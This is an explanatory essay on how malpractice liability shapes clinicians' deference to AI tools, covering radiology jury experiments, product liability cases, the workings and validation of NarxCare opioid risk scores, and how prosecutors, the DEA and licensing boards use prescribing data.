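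Radiologists had a similar problem before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors can see an abnormality for themselves once someone points it out, and then find it hard to excuse an expert for missing it. With AI, the plaintiff can add that the software flagged the abnormality at the time.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether reading a scan before seeing the AI's result changes how people judge a radiologist's error. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result, and missed the bleed both times. When the radiologist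 read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the plaintiff, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) when the radiologist read it twice.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the earlier result for a radiologist who used no AI. The study doesn't show why the extra reading helped. The radiologist in the two-reading version both looked twice and formed an independent opinion first, and participants may have given credit for either. To separate these explanations, the researchers could add a radiologist who reads the scan twice but sees the AI's result before both readings.

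Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a disagreement that turns out to be wrong "will be used against you". He adds that this leads to anxiety and follow-up tests for patients.

### When an override helps the patient but exposes the clinician

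We can use these results to see how the incentive to defer works. Let *h_f* be the probability that the patient comes to harm if the clinician follows the AI, and *v_f* the probability that a juror blames the clinician if that happens. Let *h_o* and *v_o* be the same probabilities for an override. The patient is better off with an override when

*h_o* < *h_f*

but the clinician is safer only when

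*h_o* × *v_o* < *h_f* × *v_f*

This is the comparison between *p* × *O* and *q* × *F* from the opioid case, with the chance of blame in place of the size of the penalty.

Suppose an override would reduce the risk of harm from 10 percent to 8 percent. In the brain bleed experiment, *v_f* was 0.50 and *v_o* was 0.729. A clinician who follows the AI has an exposure of 0.10 × 0.50, or 5.0 percent, and one who overrides it has an exposure of 0.08 × 0.729, or 5.8 percent. The override helps the patient but raises the clinician's risk of blame. It would lower that risk only if it brought the risk of harm below 6.9 percent, a cut of about 31 percent.

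The same calculation for the other results gives the reduction in harm that an override must achieve before it also protects the clinician:

| Case | Blame after following (*v_f*) | Blame after overriding (*v_o*) | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% | 31% |
| Brain bleed, error rates disclosed | 34.0% | 48.8% | 30% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% | 19% |
| Lung cancer, error rates disclosed | 56.4% | 73.1% | 23% |

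Disclosing the error rates reduced blame both for radiologists who had disagreed with the AI and for those who had agreed with it, so the incentive to defer hardly changed. The figures depend on the error rates the researchers chose, and each participant heard only one of those rates, while jurors in a real trial might hear both.

Reading the scan twice looks more promising. If *v_o* falls to 0.529 and *v_f* stays at 0.50, the clinician's exposure is 4.2 percent from overriding and 5.0 percent from following. But nobody in the two-reading study judged a radiologist who had followed the AI, so *v_f* might not stay at 0.50. A radiologist who correctly saw a bleed on the first reading and then dropped the finding because the AI disagreed would leave a record of the change, and jurors might judge that harshly.

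All these figures are illustrative, because mock verdicts don't measure the probability of being sued. Participants answered alone after reading a short description of a case that had already gone to court, and most injured patients never go to court. If only one harmed patient in 50 sues, the exposures in the first example fall from 5.0 and 5.8 percent to about 0.10 and 0.12 percent. Following the algorithm is still safer for the clinician, but the difference is about 1 in 6,000, while overriding it spares 1 patient in 50 from harm. A doctor might well accept the extra risk if they knew these numbers, but might not if they knew only that disagreeing with the AI looks bad in court.

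The incentive could also reverse, because the calculation assumes that harmed patients are equally likely to sue, and would win similar amounts, whether the clinician overrode the advice or followed it. If lawyers prefer cases with an ignored warning on file, overriding is riskier than calculated. The calculation also leaves out penalties that can apply when no patient is harmed, such as a licensing investigation. Discussing their own results, Tobia and colleagues argue instead that a doctor who is confident enough that the advice will cause harm should reject it, because avoiding the harm also avoids the lawsuit.

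### Why the clinician is the easiest person to sue

The company that made the software could share the blame, but often it may not. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares a clinician who takes the blame for a system she barely controls to a heat sink, the part of a machine that absorbs unwanted heat.

The argument is about British law and depends on how an injured patient chooses whom to sue. A claim against the clinician requires proof of ordinary professional negligence, whereas a product liability claim against the software company requires the patient to identify a defect and prove that it caused the injury. That takes expensive expertise when even the clinician can't see how the system works. The British statute dates from 1987 and doesn't appear to treat software supplied without hardware as a product.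 The hospital is responsible for its employee's negligence, so suing over the clinician's mistake also gives the patient a defendant who can pay.

The employer usually pays the damages, but *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (2023) argues that a lawsuit can still harm a clinician professionally and personally. To get damages from the employer this way, the patient must prove that the clinician was at fault. The paper also argues that developers have little incentive to make their systems safer than profit requires if somebody else is liable for the errors.

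Product claims are difficult in the United States too. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, describe four obstacles:

- Courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to software because it isn't a tangible object.
- For some devices that the FDA has already reviewed, federal law blocks patients from bringing injury claims in state courts. Lawyers call this preemption.
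- Most states require the patient to show that a reasonable and safer design was available, which is hard without access to the model.
- The patient also has to show that the injury was foreseeable, and a model may work well for most patients but badly for a particular group.

Judges have allowed some claims against developers to proceed. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a court upheld a claim that a confusing screen in drug-management software had led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. That defect was easier to describe than a flaw in a trained model because anyone could look at the screen.

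Contracts can also move responsibility to the clinician. The leading example is the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). Joshua Sampson, a young man with a family history of congenital heart defects, had a heart screening in 2015 at a clinic that used HeartWise's software to label each test result "normal" or "abnormal". The software wrongly classified him as normal, and he died weeks later. According to the opinion on FindLaw, a witness for the company testified that no independent doctor reviewed the results before they went back to the clinic, and that HeartWise did not exercise clinical judgment for the clinic's patients.

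The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against HeartWise because, according to Mello and Guha, the licence agreement left final decisions to the physicians and the company was not a health-care provider under state law. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a law-firm briefing, recommends that developers protect themselves by stating in marketing and training that their tools only supplement independent medical judgment. So a promise that a human will make the final decision can protect the developer from a lawsuit whether or not the human has real control.

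Hospitals can negotiate for better terms, including an indemnification clause, which is a promise by one party to cover another's losses. Mello and Guha suggest that developers agree to pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals for errors that come from misuse or poor installation. They also suggest requiring developers to carry enough insurance, since a company with no money may be unable to keep a promise to pay. They think hospitals are in a good position to bargain because many developers are competing for their business. But individual doctors rarely have a say in these contracts between hospitals and developers, and a patient can still sue the doctor regardless of who ends up paying.

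When no clinician is involved, the developer cannot shift responsibility to one. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes *Winters v. OpenAI*, a pending lawsuit over the chatbot ChatGPT that includes product liability and other claims. The outcome may show how courts treat medical software used without a professional, though a consumer chatbot differs in many ways from a tool that a hospital buys.

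### How worried should clinicians be?

Very few courts have decided cases like these. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions worth studying on physical injuries from software, including some about ordinary software and some outside medicine. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, and Mello notes that few negligent injuries become claims. Juries still influence settlements, because each side decides what to offer or accept partly by guessing what a jury would do. But there are too few decisions to estimate a clinician's actual risk.

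An opaque model can also protect clinicians. A patient has to prove that the clinician acted unreasonably in accepting or rejecting the AI's output, and Mello points out that this is hard if nobody can explain the output. Proving it is easier with a simple score whose components appear on the screen.

Clinicians can also be sued or blamed for following an algorithm's bad advice. In *Sampson*, the physicians had agreed with the software's result, and the claim against them went forward to trial on the allegation that they should have questioned it or reached the right answer themselves. In the brain bleed experiment, half of the participants blamed the radiologist who had made the same mistake as the AI.

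Equal blame for following and overriding an algorithm makes the liability sink a weaker explanation for deference, because it gives clinicians no reason to follow advice they doubt. Lawton and colleagues warn that many clinicians may turn the software off. The radiology experiments did find unequal blame, since participants blamed radiologists more for missing a finding if the AI had flagged it. The experiments didn't test the opposite mistake, in which a radiologist rejects an AI's all-clear and sends a healthy patient for more tests.

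There is good evidence that clinicians fear being sued. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* (2022), clinicians worried about liability if they failed to respond to a high risk score or responded too slowly. They saw the score differently from information in a patient's notes or an ordinary screening questionnaire. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) were wary of the legal risk when their assessment differed from the AI's. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52 percent of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, though the question wasn't about AI.

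None of these studies measured whether the fear changes how often clinicians follow AI advice. Tacconelli and colleagues suggest only that malpractice norms may affect physicians indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers. A hospital group that works in several states could test the effect by recording each doctor's opinion before showing the AI's advice, then comparing how often doctors abandon their first opinion under stricter and more lenient malpractice laws.

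## What do opioid prescribing tools tell the prescriber?

The prescriber in the hypothetical case cut his patient's dose because he expected others to hold her high score against him. Whether a score should have that influence depends on what goes into it and how well it identifies patients who overdose. In many US states, the score would come from NarxCare, a Bamboo Health program that calculates scores from records of dispensed drugs and displays them in the patient's chart.

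### From the pharmacy to the chart

When a pharmacy dispenses a controlled drug, it sends the state's PDMP a record of the patient, prescriber, drug, amount and number of days the supply should last. NarxCare calculates scores from these records and displays them when a clinician looks the patient up, which most states require before a prescription. Hospitals can also add the scores to their electronic records. Many hospitals display them beside vital signs such as blood pressure, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023). The company encourages clinicians to look at the scores early in the visit, which may increase their influence, since physicians seem to defer more to advice they see first.

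Pharmacists see the scores too. A pharmacy may refuse to fill a prescription that the doctor has decided to write, as Anson points out in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* (Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues, 2025) cites testimony from a senior pharmacy director who worried that pharmacists would make "knee-jerk" decisions from the score alone.

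Kabella and colleagues write that 52 of 54 American PDMPs have adopted NarxCare, but Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions* gives a figure of more than 20 states, along with five of the six major pharmacy retailers. Bamboo also runs the PDMPs of more than 40 states and territories, some of which don't use NarxCare, and the higher figure may include those.

### How the Narx Scores work

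NarxCare gives each patient three Narx Scores, one each for narcotics (here meaning opioids), sedatives and stimulants. Each score runs from 000 to 999 and combines two numbers. The first two digits compare the patient's exposure with that of other people in the state's prescription drug monitoring program, and the last digit is the number of active prescriptions. A Narcotic Score of 504 therefore means a relative exposure of 50 and four active opioid prescriptions.

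Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) sets out the calculation. For the Narcotic Score, the software counts:

- the patient's prescribers
- her pharmacies
- her total opioid dose in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), a common unit for comparing different opioids
- her total sedative dose, in a similar unit
- the days on which prescriptions from different prescribers overlap

It counts each of these over the past two months, six months, year and two years, and converts every count to a rank from 0 to 99 within the state. It then averages the four ranks for each factor and combines the averages:

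(prescribers + pharmacies + 3 × opioid dose + sedative dose + 2 × overlap) / 8

The patient in Bamboo's example has average ranks of 77 for prescribers, 61 for pharmacies, 84 for opioid dose, 0 for sedatives and 57 for overlap. The formula gives 63. The last digit is her number of active prescriptions, which is two, so her score is 632.

Half of the score's weight goes to doses and half to what Bamboo calls "behaviors", meaning prescribers, pharmacies and overlaps. A patient on a high dose from one doctor can get the same score as a patient on low doses from many doctors, and Bamboo tells clinicians to read the underlying records to find out which is the case. A patient who takes only sedatives still gets a Narcotic Score above zero, which Bamboo intends as a reminder that combining sedatives with opioids is dangerous.

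A raised Narx Score is not evidence of misuse. Bamboo expects patients who take large amounts of medication according to guidelines, from one prescriber and one pharmacy, to score between 200 and 500. In the state it used as a reference, 78 percent of patients scored 200 or less. A patient whose doctor properly treats her chronic pain with opioids can therefore score higher than most others in the database.

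### The Overdose Risk Score

The Overdose Risk Score (ORS) also runs from 000 to 999, but Bamboo built it differently. The company took more than 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who died of unintentional overdoses between 2013 and 2016, and compared them with about 500,000 patients who had received controlled drugs and had not died this way. It used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several factors together relate to the odds of an outcome. It revised the model in 2023, and the current version has ten inputs:

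| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Medication for opioid use disorder | 30.4% |
| High-risk prescriptions in the past year, such as OxyContin, fentanyl patches or any opioid above 120 MME a day | 18.9% |
| Male gender | 15.8% |
| Number of pharmacies in the past year | 10.1% |
| Age, with the highest weight in middle age | up to 6.3% |
| Overlapping opioid or sedative prescriptions | 6.1% |
| More than six opioid prescriptions in the past year | 4.9% |
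| Overlap of opioids with benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives) | under 1% |
| Days' supply of short-acting opioids | under 1% |
| Long-term opioid use, which lowers the score | under 1% |

The input with the most weight is a history of taking medicines such as methadone or buprenorphine for opioid addiction. The link with overdose is unsurprising, because patients who take these medicines for addiction have had an addiction. But the medicines are also the standard treatment, and the danger is that a prescriber will read the high score as a reason to stop them. For this input, Bamboo cites a study of overdoses that occurred after patients had stopped taking buprenorphine.

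Some patients score fairly high without any opioid prescriptions. In one of the manual's examples, a 56-year-old man whose only listed prescription is for testosterone has an ORS of 320 because of his age and sex. The weight on male gender is puzzling because Bamboo matched the people who died with survivors of the same age and gender. Both groups should therefore have the same proportion of men, and a model built on them shouldn't associate being male with higher risk.

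Kabella and colleagues complain that the criteria and their weights are not public. The 2024 manual now discloses much of this information, and the newer display shows the main factors behind each patient's ORS. But the manual doesn't give the equation that turns the ten inputs into a score, and it gives only sample versions of the tables that rank patients within a state. A prescriber can therefore see that using several pharmacies raised a patient's ORS, but can't work out what the score would have been if she had used only one. The system that matched death records to patients is also proprietary.

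### Two patients with the same risk

Suppose two women of the same age have the same illness, take the same opioid at the same dose, and are equally likely to overdose. Each has received three prescriptions in the past two months. The first got all of hers from one doctor and filled them at one pharmacy. The second got hers from a rheumatologist, a surgeon and a pain specialist who had agreed on the treatment. She used three pharmacies because two ran out of the drug. Both women refilled a few days early.

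| Input | First patient | Second patient | Effect on second patient's Narcotic Score | Effect on second patient's ORS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 1 | 3 | Raises it | Not an input |
| Pharmacies | 1 | 3 | Raises it | Raises it |
| Overlap between different prescribers | None | A few days | Raises it | May raise it |
| Total opioid dose | Same | Same | None | None |

In Bamboo's sample tables, going from one prescriber to three within two months raises the prescriber rank from 19 to 51, and going from one pharmacy to three raises the pharmacy rank from 25 to 63. The early refills count as overlap in the second patient's Narcotic Score but not in the first patient's, because the software doesn't count overlaps between prescriptions from the same doctor.

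If the three specialists hadn't known about one another, the higher scores would have been a useful warning. The PDMP doesn't record whether doctors have coordinated their care, so the software scores coordinated and uncoordinated care the same way. Bamboo acknowledges the problem in an example of a man with 17 prescribers, saying that his clinic may simply have many doctors.

In the invented case, the two colleagues who covered the prescriber's leave would raise his patient's Narcotic Score. The older ORS also counted prescribers, but the current one doesn't, so the patient's ORS might not have changed unless the colleagues' prescriptions overlapped with the prescriber's. He could therefore get different impressions of the same two months from two scores on the same screen.

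### Criminal records and other outside data

Critics say NarxCare uses far more than pharmacy records. Oliva (2022), in *Dosing Discrimination*, writes that Bamboo Health admits to collecting information from health records, court records, and criminal and sexual trauma histories. She argues that such data, along with how patients pay and how far they travel, probably inflate the scores of women, racial minorities and poor or rural patients. The company denies that NarxCare has ever contained criminal history, medical claims, sexual assault history or electronic health record data. It also says its analytics leave out race, insurance status and payment method.

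The company's older marketing is hard to reconcile with the denial. The *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019), published when the company was called Appriss Health, describes "Predictive Risk Scores" that combine PDMP data with other sources, which "may include" medical claims, electronic health records, ambulance data and criminal justice data. The sheet shows that the company advertised the ability to use such data, but not that any state ever supplied it. The input lists that Bamboo published in 2023 and 2024 contain only PDMP data.

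Part of Oliva's objection holds even if the denial is true. A patient who lives far from a specialist, or whose local pharmacy often runs out, may need more prescribers and pharmacies than a patient in a city with good insurance. Counting prescribers and pharmacies can therefore raise the scores of people with poor access to care, even without outside data.

### How well do the scores identify patients at risk?

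*A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found three public studies of the ORS, all on small groups of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score somewhat predicted opioid-related outcomes, but only about as well as simpler warning signs did. Nobody had published an analysis of whether it worked equally well for different groups of patients, or tested whether using it reduced overdoses or improved prescribing.

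NarxCare's three simple warnings are about as good as its Narcotic Score at indicating the risk of overdose death. The warnings are for patients with more than five prescribers in a year, more than four pharmacies in 90 days, or an average dose above 40 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) over two years with more than 100 MME at some point. *Explain these Additional Risk Indicators*, a guide for NarxCare users, reports that the three together had odds ratios for overdose death statistically equivalent to the Narcotic Score's. A doctor could check all three without an algorithm and would know exactly what they meant.

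The Narcotic Score has some independent support. *Validation and Threshold Identification of a Prescription Drug Monitoring Program* (Cochran, Brown and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use. Anson reports that the study covered nearly 1,500 patients in Ohio and Indiana and that the score was 86.5 percent accurate at identifying those at low risk of misuse. That accuracy supports using the score as a first screen, but the questionnaire measures risky drug use, not deaths.

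The Veterans Health Administration has tested its own tool, STORM, much more thoroughly. Its developers checked the predictions on 1,135,601 patients, almost everyone to whom the agency had prescribed an opioid in 2010. Researchers then ran randomised evaluations of a prevention programme that used the tool. The developers' checks also showed that STORM predicts less well for older, female and non-white veterans.

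Bamboo has since published its own figures for the ORS. It tested both versions on records from a second state, covering about 400 people who died of overdoses between 2017 and 2023 and about 32,000 who did not. The older version flagged 63 percent of the people who died and 59 percent of the others, which is barely better than chance. The company attributes this to illegal opioids, which don't appear in a PDMP, causing many more of the deaths, and to more patients taking medication for addiction.

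The company reports much better results for the revised version: it flagged 75 percent of those who died and only 27 percent of the others, with a precision of 73 percent. Precision is the share of flagged patients who had the outcome, so a prescriber might conclude that nearly three in four flagged patients died. But 75 percent of 400 is 300 people, and 27 percent of 32,000 is 8,640. Only about 3 percent of the flagged patients would have died. The reported precision makes sense only if half of the patients in the calculation had died:

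0.75 / (0.75 + 0.27) ≈ 0.73

In ordinary practice overdose deaths are rarer than in Bamboo's sample, so the true figure would be lower still.

Bamboo also published the odds of overdose death at each level of the revised score, relative to patients below 200:

| ORS | Odds ratio in the original state | Odds ratio in the second state |
|---|---|---|
| 000–199 | 1 | 1 |
| 200–299 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 300–399 | 14.3 | 3.8 |
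| 400–499 | 64.3 | 4.7 |
| 500 and above | 182 to 841 | 4.8 |

In the state where Bamboo developed the model, patients with higher scores had far higher odds of death. In the second state, patients who scored above 500 had only slightly higher odds than those who scored in the 200s. The second sample had few deaths among the highest-scoring patients, so the true difference could be larger, but a doctor has little reason from these results to treat a 600 as far more alarming than a 250.

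The second state's counts also conflict with Bamboo's reported accuracy. Flagging everyone who scored 300 or above would catch the reported 75 percent of deaths, but it would also flag about 64 percent of survivors, not the reported 27 percent. No other cutoff gives both reported rates, and the gap is too large for rounding to explain. Bamboo may have calculated the rates from a different group of patients.

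Kabella and colleagues wrote in 2025 that NarxCare still lacked rigorous, independent validation. The electronic records company Epic sells a rival opioid risk score, which *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* tested on 704,764 patients in three health systems. According to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*, 2,362 patients had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, and the tool had flagged 185 of them, or 8 percent. Of the patients it rated low risk, 99.7 percent had neither outcome. But these outcomes are so rare that a tool that rated everyone low risk would also have been right 99.7 percent of the time.

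### Does the Overdose Risk Score predict overdose?

Bamboo now says that the ORS does not predict whether a patient will die of an overdose. Its manual describes the score as a measure of how closely a patient's characteristics and prescriptions correlate with those of people who died of an overdose. In its FAQ, the company rejects a comparison with credit scores because, it says, credit scores are predictive.

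Earlier descriptions instead presented the ORS as a measure of risk. The 2019 product sheet listed it among its "Predictive Risk Scores". *Overdose Risk Score*, an older tutorial for Texas users, said that the score represented the risk of unintentional overdose death and that this risk doubled about every 100 points. As late as September 2023, the overview described the ORS as an indicator of the "likelihood of an unintentional overdose death", although Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Fact Sheet* (2023) already described it in terms of correlation.

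The current wording is partly right. Bamboo chose how many survivors to compare with the people who died, so the model can rank patients but can't directly give anyone's chance of dying. But ranking patients by how closely they resemble people who died of overdoses is a form of prediction, and the company still advertises the score's precision and recall (the share of deaths it flags), which measure how well a model predicts. A prescriber would have no reason to look at the score if it had no bearing on overdose risk.

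Bamboo has been more consistent about who makes the decision. It says the scores support clinical judgment but do not replace it, and should not be the sole reason to provide or refuse a drug. It also lists risk factors the ORS leaves out, including depression, lung disease and previous overdoses. This advice is sound and accurately describes the prescriber's formal control. But McElfresh and colleagues found the company's guidance contradictory. Its marketing described the ORS as a way to raise awareness, not as a basis for clinical decisions, while its user guides recommended specific actions for different score ranges.

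### The petitions to the FDA

In spring 2023, the Center for U.S. Policy petitioned the FDA to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device, one that breaks federal rules on device labeling and registration. The Center argued that NarxCare had to meet the rules for devices and did not qualify for the exemption from FDA oversight that covers some decision-support software. It asked the agency to send Bamboo a warning letter and start a mandatory recall. Lynn Webster, a pain specialist who helped bring the petition, told Anson that doctors need enough information about a score to override it, and that he could find none publicly available.

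The FDA responded to the petition on 21 July 2023, according to *CDRH Petitions*, its list of petitions about devices. Anson reports that the agency rejected the petition on procedural grounds, as "not within the scope" of the petition process. The FDA therefore did not decide whether NarxCare is a medical device or whether its scores are safe to use. In March 2025 a patient group, The Doctor Patient Forum, asked the agency to classify and regulate NarxCare as a device. As of April 2026, the list showed no response to this second request.

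### Opioid makers and prescribing software

James Huizenga, an emergency physician in Ohio, developed NarxCare's first algorithm in 2010 and later patented the software. Kabella and colleagues used documents from opioid lawsuits to trace how it spread. In 2017 Virginia's governor announced a $3.1 million grant from Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, to connect NarxCare to doctors' electronic records. An industry coalition also lobbied the FDA that year to require risk assessment through a national system built around the software. Kabella and colleagues argue that such tools helped the industry blame the opioid crisis on individual patients and doctors. The grant shows that Purdue saw some advantage in NarxCare, but not that the company influenced how the software calculates scores.

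In another case, an opioid maker did influence the software. In January 2020 the US Justice Department announced that Practice Fusion, an electronic health records company, would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. The department said Practice Fusion had sought nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer for an alert meant to make doctors prescribe more extended-release opioids. It said the company had also let drug companies help design alerts, including the criteria for when they appeared.

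Practice Fusion's alert encouraged prescribing, while a high NarxCare score tends to discourage it. A doctor who accepted either without question could harm a patient by prescribing an unnecessary opioid or withholding a needed one. A doctor also couldn't have judged the Practice Fusion alert properly without knowing who had paid for it.

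## What can licensing boards and the DEA do with prescribing data?

The pharmacy records used to calculate a patient's risk score also identify her doctor, so officials can sort them by prescriber. Prosecutors, the DEA and state licensing boards can all use these records against a doctor. Each works under different rules, so a defence that works against a criminal charge may not be enough to keep a DEA registration or a state licence.

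### The duty to check the database

State laws differ in when a prescriber must check the PDMP and what else the visit must include. New York requires a check before almost every prescription for a controlled drug. California requires one before the first prescription and then at least every six months. Kentucky requires doctors prescribing the stronger opioids to review the past 12 months of records, examine the patient and write a treatment plan, then check the records again at least every three months. All three states make exceptions, such as for hospice care.

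These three states' laws require prescribers to check the records, but none requires them to follow a risk score. Kentucky comes closest, because its doctors must make appropriate use of the records in treating the patient, but it lets them decide what is appropriate. A doctor who skips the check breaks the law even if the prescription was right, while one who checks, sees a high score and keeps the dose has met the requirement. Other states' laws vary, so a duty to follow the score could exist elsewhere.

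Checking a patient's prescription history can lead a doctor to prescribe more. *An inevitable wave of prescription drug monitoring programs* (Islam and McRae, 2014) describes an Ohio emergency department where clinicians changed their opioid prescription in 41 percent of cases after seeing the history. In 39 percent of those changes, the patient received more than the clinician had planned. A clean record can reassure a doctor who suspected that a patient was collecting drugs from several clinics.

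But a check also leaves evidence, because PDMPs generally log who looked up which patient and when. The prescriber in the invented case could not later claim he didn't know that other doctors had written prescriptions for his patient. In *Dosing Discrimination*, Oliva doubts that doctors' reliance on the scores is truly voluntary when the DEA uses the same databases to choose whom to investigate. The risk of investigation can put pressure on doctors even where the law leaves the decision to them.

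### One standard, three kinds of penalty

The federal regulation *Purpose of issue of prescription* (eCFR) requires that a prescription for a controlled drug have a legitimate medical purpose and that the practitioner who writes it be acting in the usual course of professional practice. It sets no maximum dose and doesn't mention scores. It also doesn't define either phrase, so the two sides in a dispute often call expert witnesses to describe what competent doctors do.

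| | Criminal prosecution | DEA registration | State medical licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A jury, or a judge sitting alone | The DEA's Administrator | The state board |
| Main question | Did the doctor knowingly prescribe without authority? | Is the registration inconsistent with the public interest? | Did the doctor break the state's rules of practice? |
| Must the doctor have known it was wrong? | Yes | No | Depends on the state and the charge |
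| Most serious penalty | Prison, up to 20 years per count for drugs such as oxycodone | Loss of the power to prescribe controlled drugs | Loss of the power to practise |

### What prosecutors must prove after *Ruan*

Federal law makes it a crime to distribute a controlled drug "knowingly or intentionally" except as authorised. Doctors nearly always know that they are writing a prescription. In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court considered whether, to be convicted, they must also know that they have no authority to write it.

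The Court held that once a doctor produces evidence that a prescription was authorised, the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that she knew it wasn't, or intended to act without authority. It reasoned that authorisation distinguishes ordinary medicine from a crime, that the penalties are heavy, and that the regulation is too vague to mark the boundary. With a weaker requirement, courts could punish doctors for prescribing that was lawful but close to that boundary, a danger the Court called "overdeterrence".

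The government had proposed a different test, under which doctors would avoid conviction only if they had made an objectively reasonable effort to prescribe properly. The Court objected that guilt would then depend on what a hypothetical reasonable doctor thought rather than what the defendant thought. The government also warned that bad doctors would go free by claiming eccentric views about their authority. The Court rejected this argument too. The risk is limited because a jury doesn't have to believe the claim, and the more unreasonable the belief, the easier it is to conclude that the doctor never held it.

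According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the court of appeals vacated Xiulu Ruan's and John Patrick Couch's convictions for unlawful distribution after the *Ruan* decision sent the case back to it, though both men continued to dispute other convictions.

Doctors cannot set their own legal standards for prescribing. Kirsten Ball, a physician who prescribed large quantities of oxycodone from a home office, wanted the jury to decide whether she had knowingly departed from the course of "her" professional practice. On her reading, a doctor who routinely overprescribed would be acting within the usual course of her own practice. The trial judge deleted the word "her", and the jury convicted Ball of conspiracy and 19 counts of distribution. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit upheld the convictions in *United States of America v. Kirsten Van Steenberg Ball*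 (2026). The court held that professional standards determine whether a prescription is authorised, and the doctor's knowledge or intent determines whether an unauthorised one is a crime.

The opioid prescriber in the invented case would therefore be hard to convict for keeping his patient's dose. He thinks the dose is right for her and can explain why the score rose. The score would be evidence that he was warned, but not that he believed the warning.

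### Losing a DEA registration without knowing of any wrongdoing

*Ruan*'s requirement of knowledge or intent doesn't apply when the DEA revokes a doctor's registration. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Sualeh Kamal Ashraf versus United States Drug Enforcement Administration* (2025), a Florida doctor at a weight-loss clinic argued that the DEA could not revoke his registration unless it found that he had knowingly broken the rules. The court disagreed because the revocation statute, unlike the criminal one, contains no mention of knowledge or intent. The DEA has long held that even innocent misconduct can justify revocation.

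The process begins when the DEA serves an order to show cause, which sets out the alleged violations and the laws involved. The doctor has 30 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, and may also submit a plan for correcting the problems. If there is a hearing, the judge sends a report to the DEA's Administrator, who makes the final decision. The Administrator considers five factors:

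- the doctor's controls against diversion, which means the movement of medical drugs into illegal use
- compliance with state and local law
- convictions connected with controlled drugs
- past experience in distributing them
- anything else that bears on public health and safety

One factor can be enough to show that a doctor's registration is inconsistent with the public interest. The government has to prove this first, and then the doctor has to show why the DEA can still trust him. If he appeals to a court, the judges accept the DEA's findings of fact as long as a reasonable person could regard the evidence as adequate, even if they would have decided differently.

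Ashraf's case was weak on the facts. The DEA found at least 35 prescriptions without records of a proper doctor-patient relationship, and the clinic could not account for 25,000 doses of phentermine, a weight-loss drug. He blamed the clinic's owner for forging his signature, but he had admitted leaving her pre-signed prescription pads, and he never requested a hearing. The legal rule also applies to more careful doctors, however. Under it, the Administrator counted Ashraf's refusal to accept responsibility against him, so a doctor who sincerely defends an unusual dose risks the same criticism if the agency decides the dose was improper.

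The DEA can also suspend a registration before any hearing if it finds an imminent danger to public health or safety. It suspended a Utah physician's registration on 28 May 2025 and proposed permanent revocation in the same order, according to its *Jason Vanshaar, M.D.; Decision and Order* (2026). A suspended doctor's pain patients need another prescriber immediately, even if the doctor contests the allegations.

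*Ruan* doesn't govern state boards' standards either, because it interpreted a federal criminal statute. Florida law presumes that prescribing a drug in excessive or inappropriate quantities falls outside professional practice, "without regard to his or her intent". A Florida doctor can therefore face discipline despite an honest belief that would defeat a criminal charge. As the Eleventh Circuit notes, the DEA may also revoke a doctor's registration because a state has suspended or revoked the doctor's licence.

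### How investigators get the records

New Hampshire law requires police to get a court order before they can see records in the state's PDMP. The order must be based on probable cause, which means good grounds to think that the records contain evidence of a crime. In June 2018 the DEA instead sent the database's manager, Michelle Ricco Jonas, an administrative subpoena, which the agency can issue without asking a judge. The agency sought all records about one person since February 2016.

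Ricco Jonas refused to comply with the subpoena. She argued that the federal statute did not allow it because its real target was the state, and that patients had a constitutional right to privacy in their prescriptions. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments in *United States Department of Justice v. Michelle Ricco Jonas* (2022). A court will enforce such a subpoena if the purpose is lawful, the records are relevant, the demand describes them adequately and the agency has followed its procedures, a standard much easier to meet than probable cause.

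Ricco Jonas's side based its privacy argument on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant for records of where a person's mobile phone had been. It hoped courts would treat prescriptions the same way. But the First Circuit applied the older rule that people generally lose constitutional protection for information they share with a third party, such as a pharmacy, and stressed how closely the government already regulates controlled drugs.

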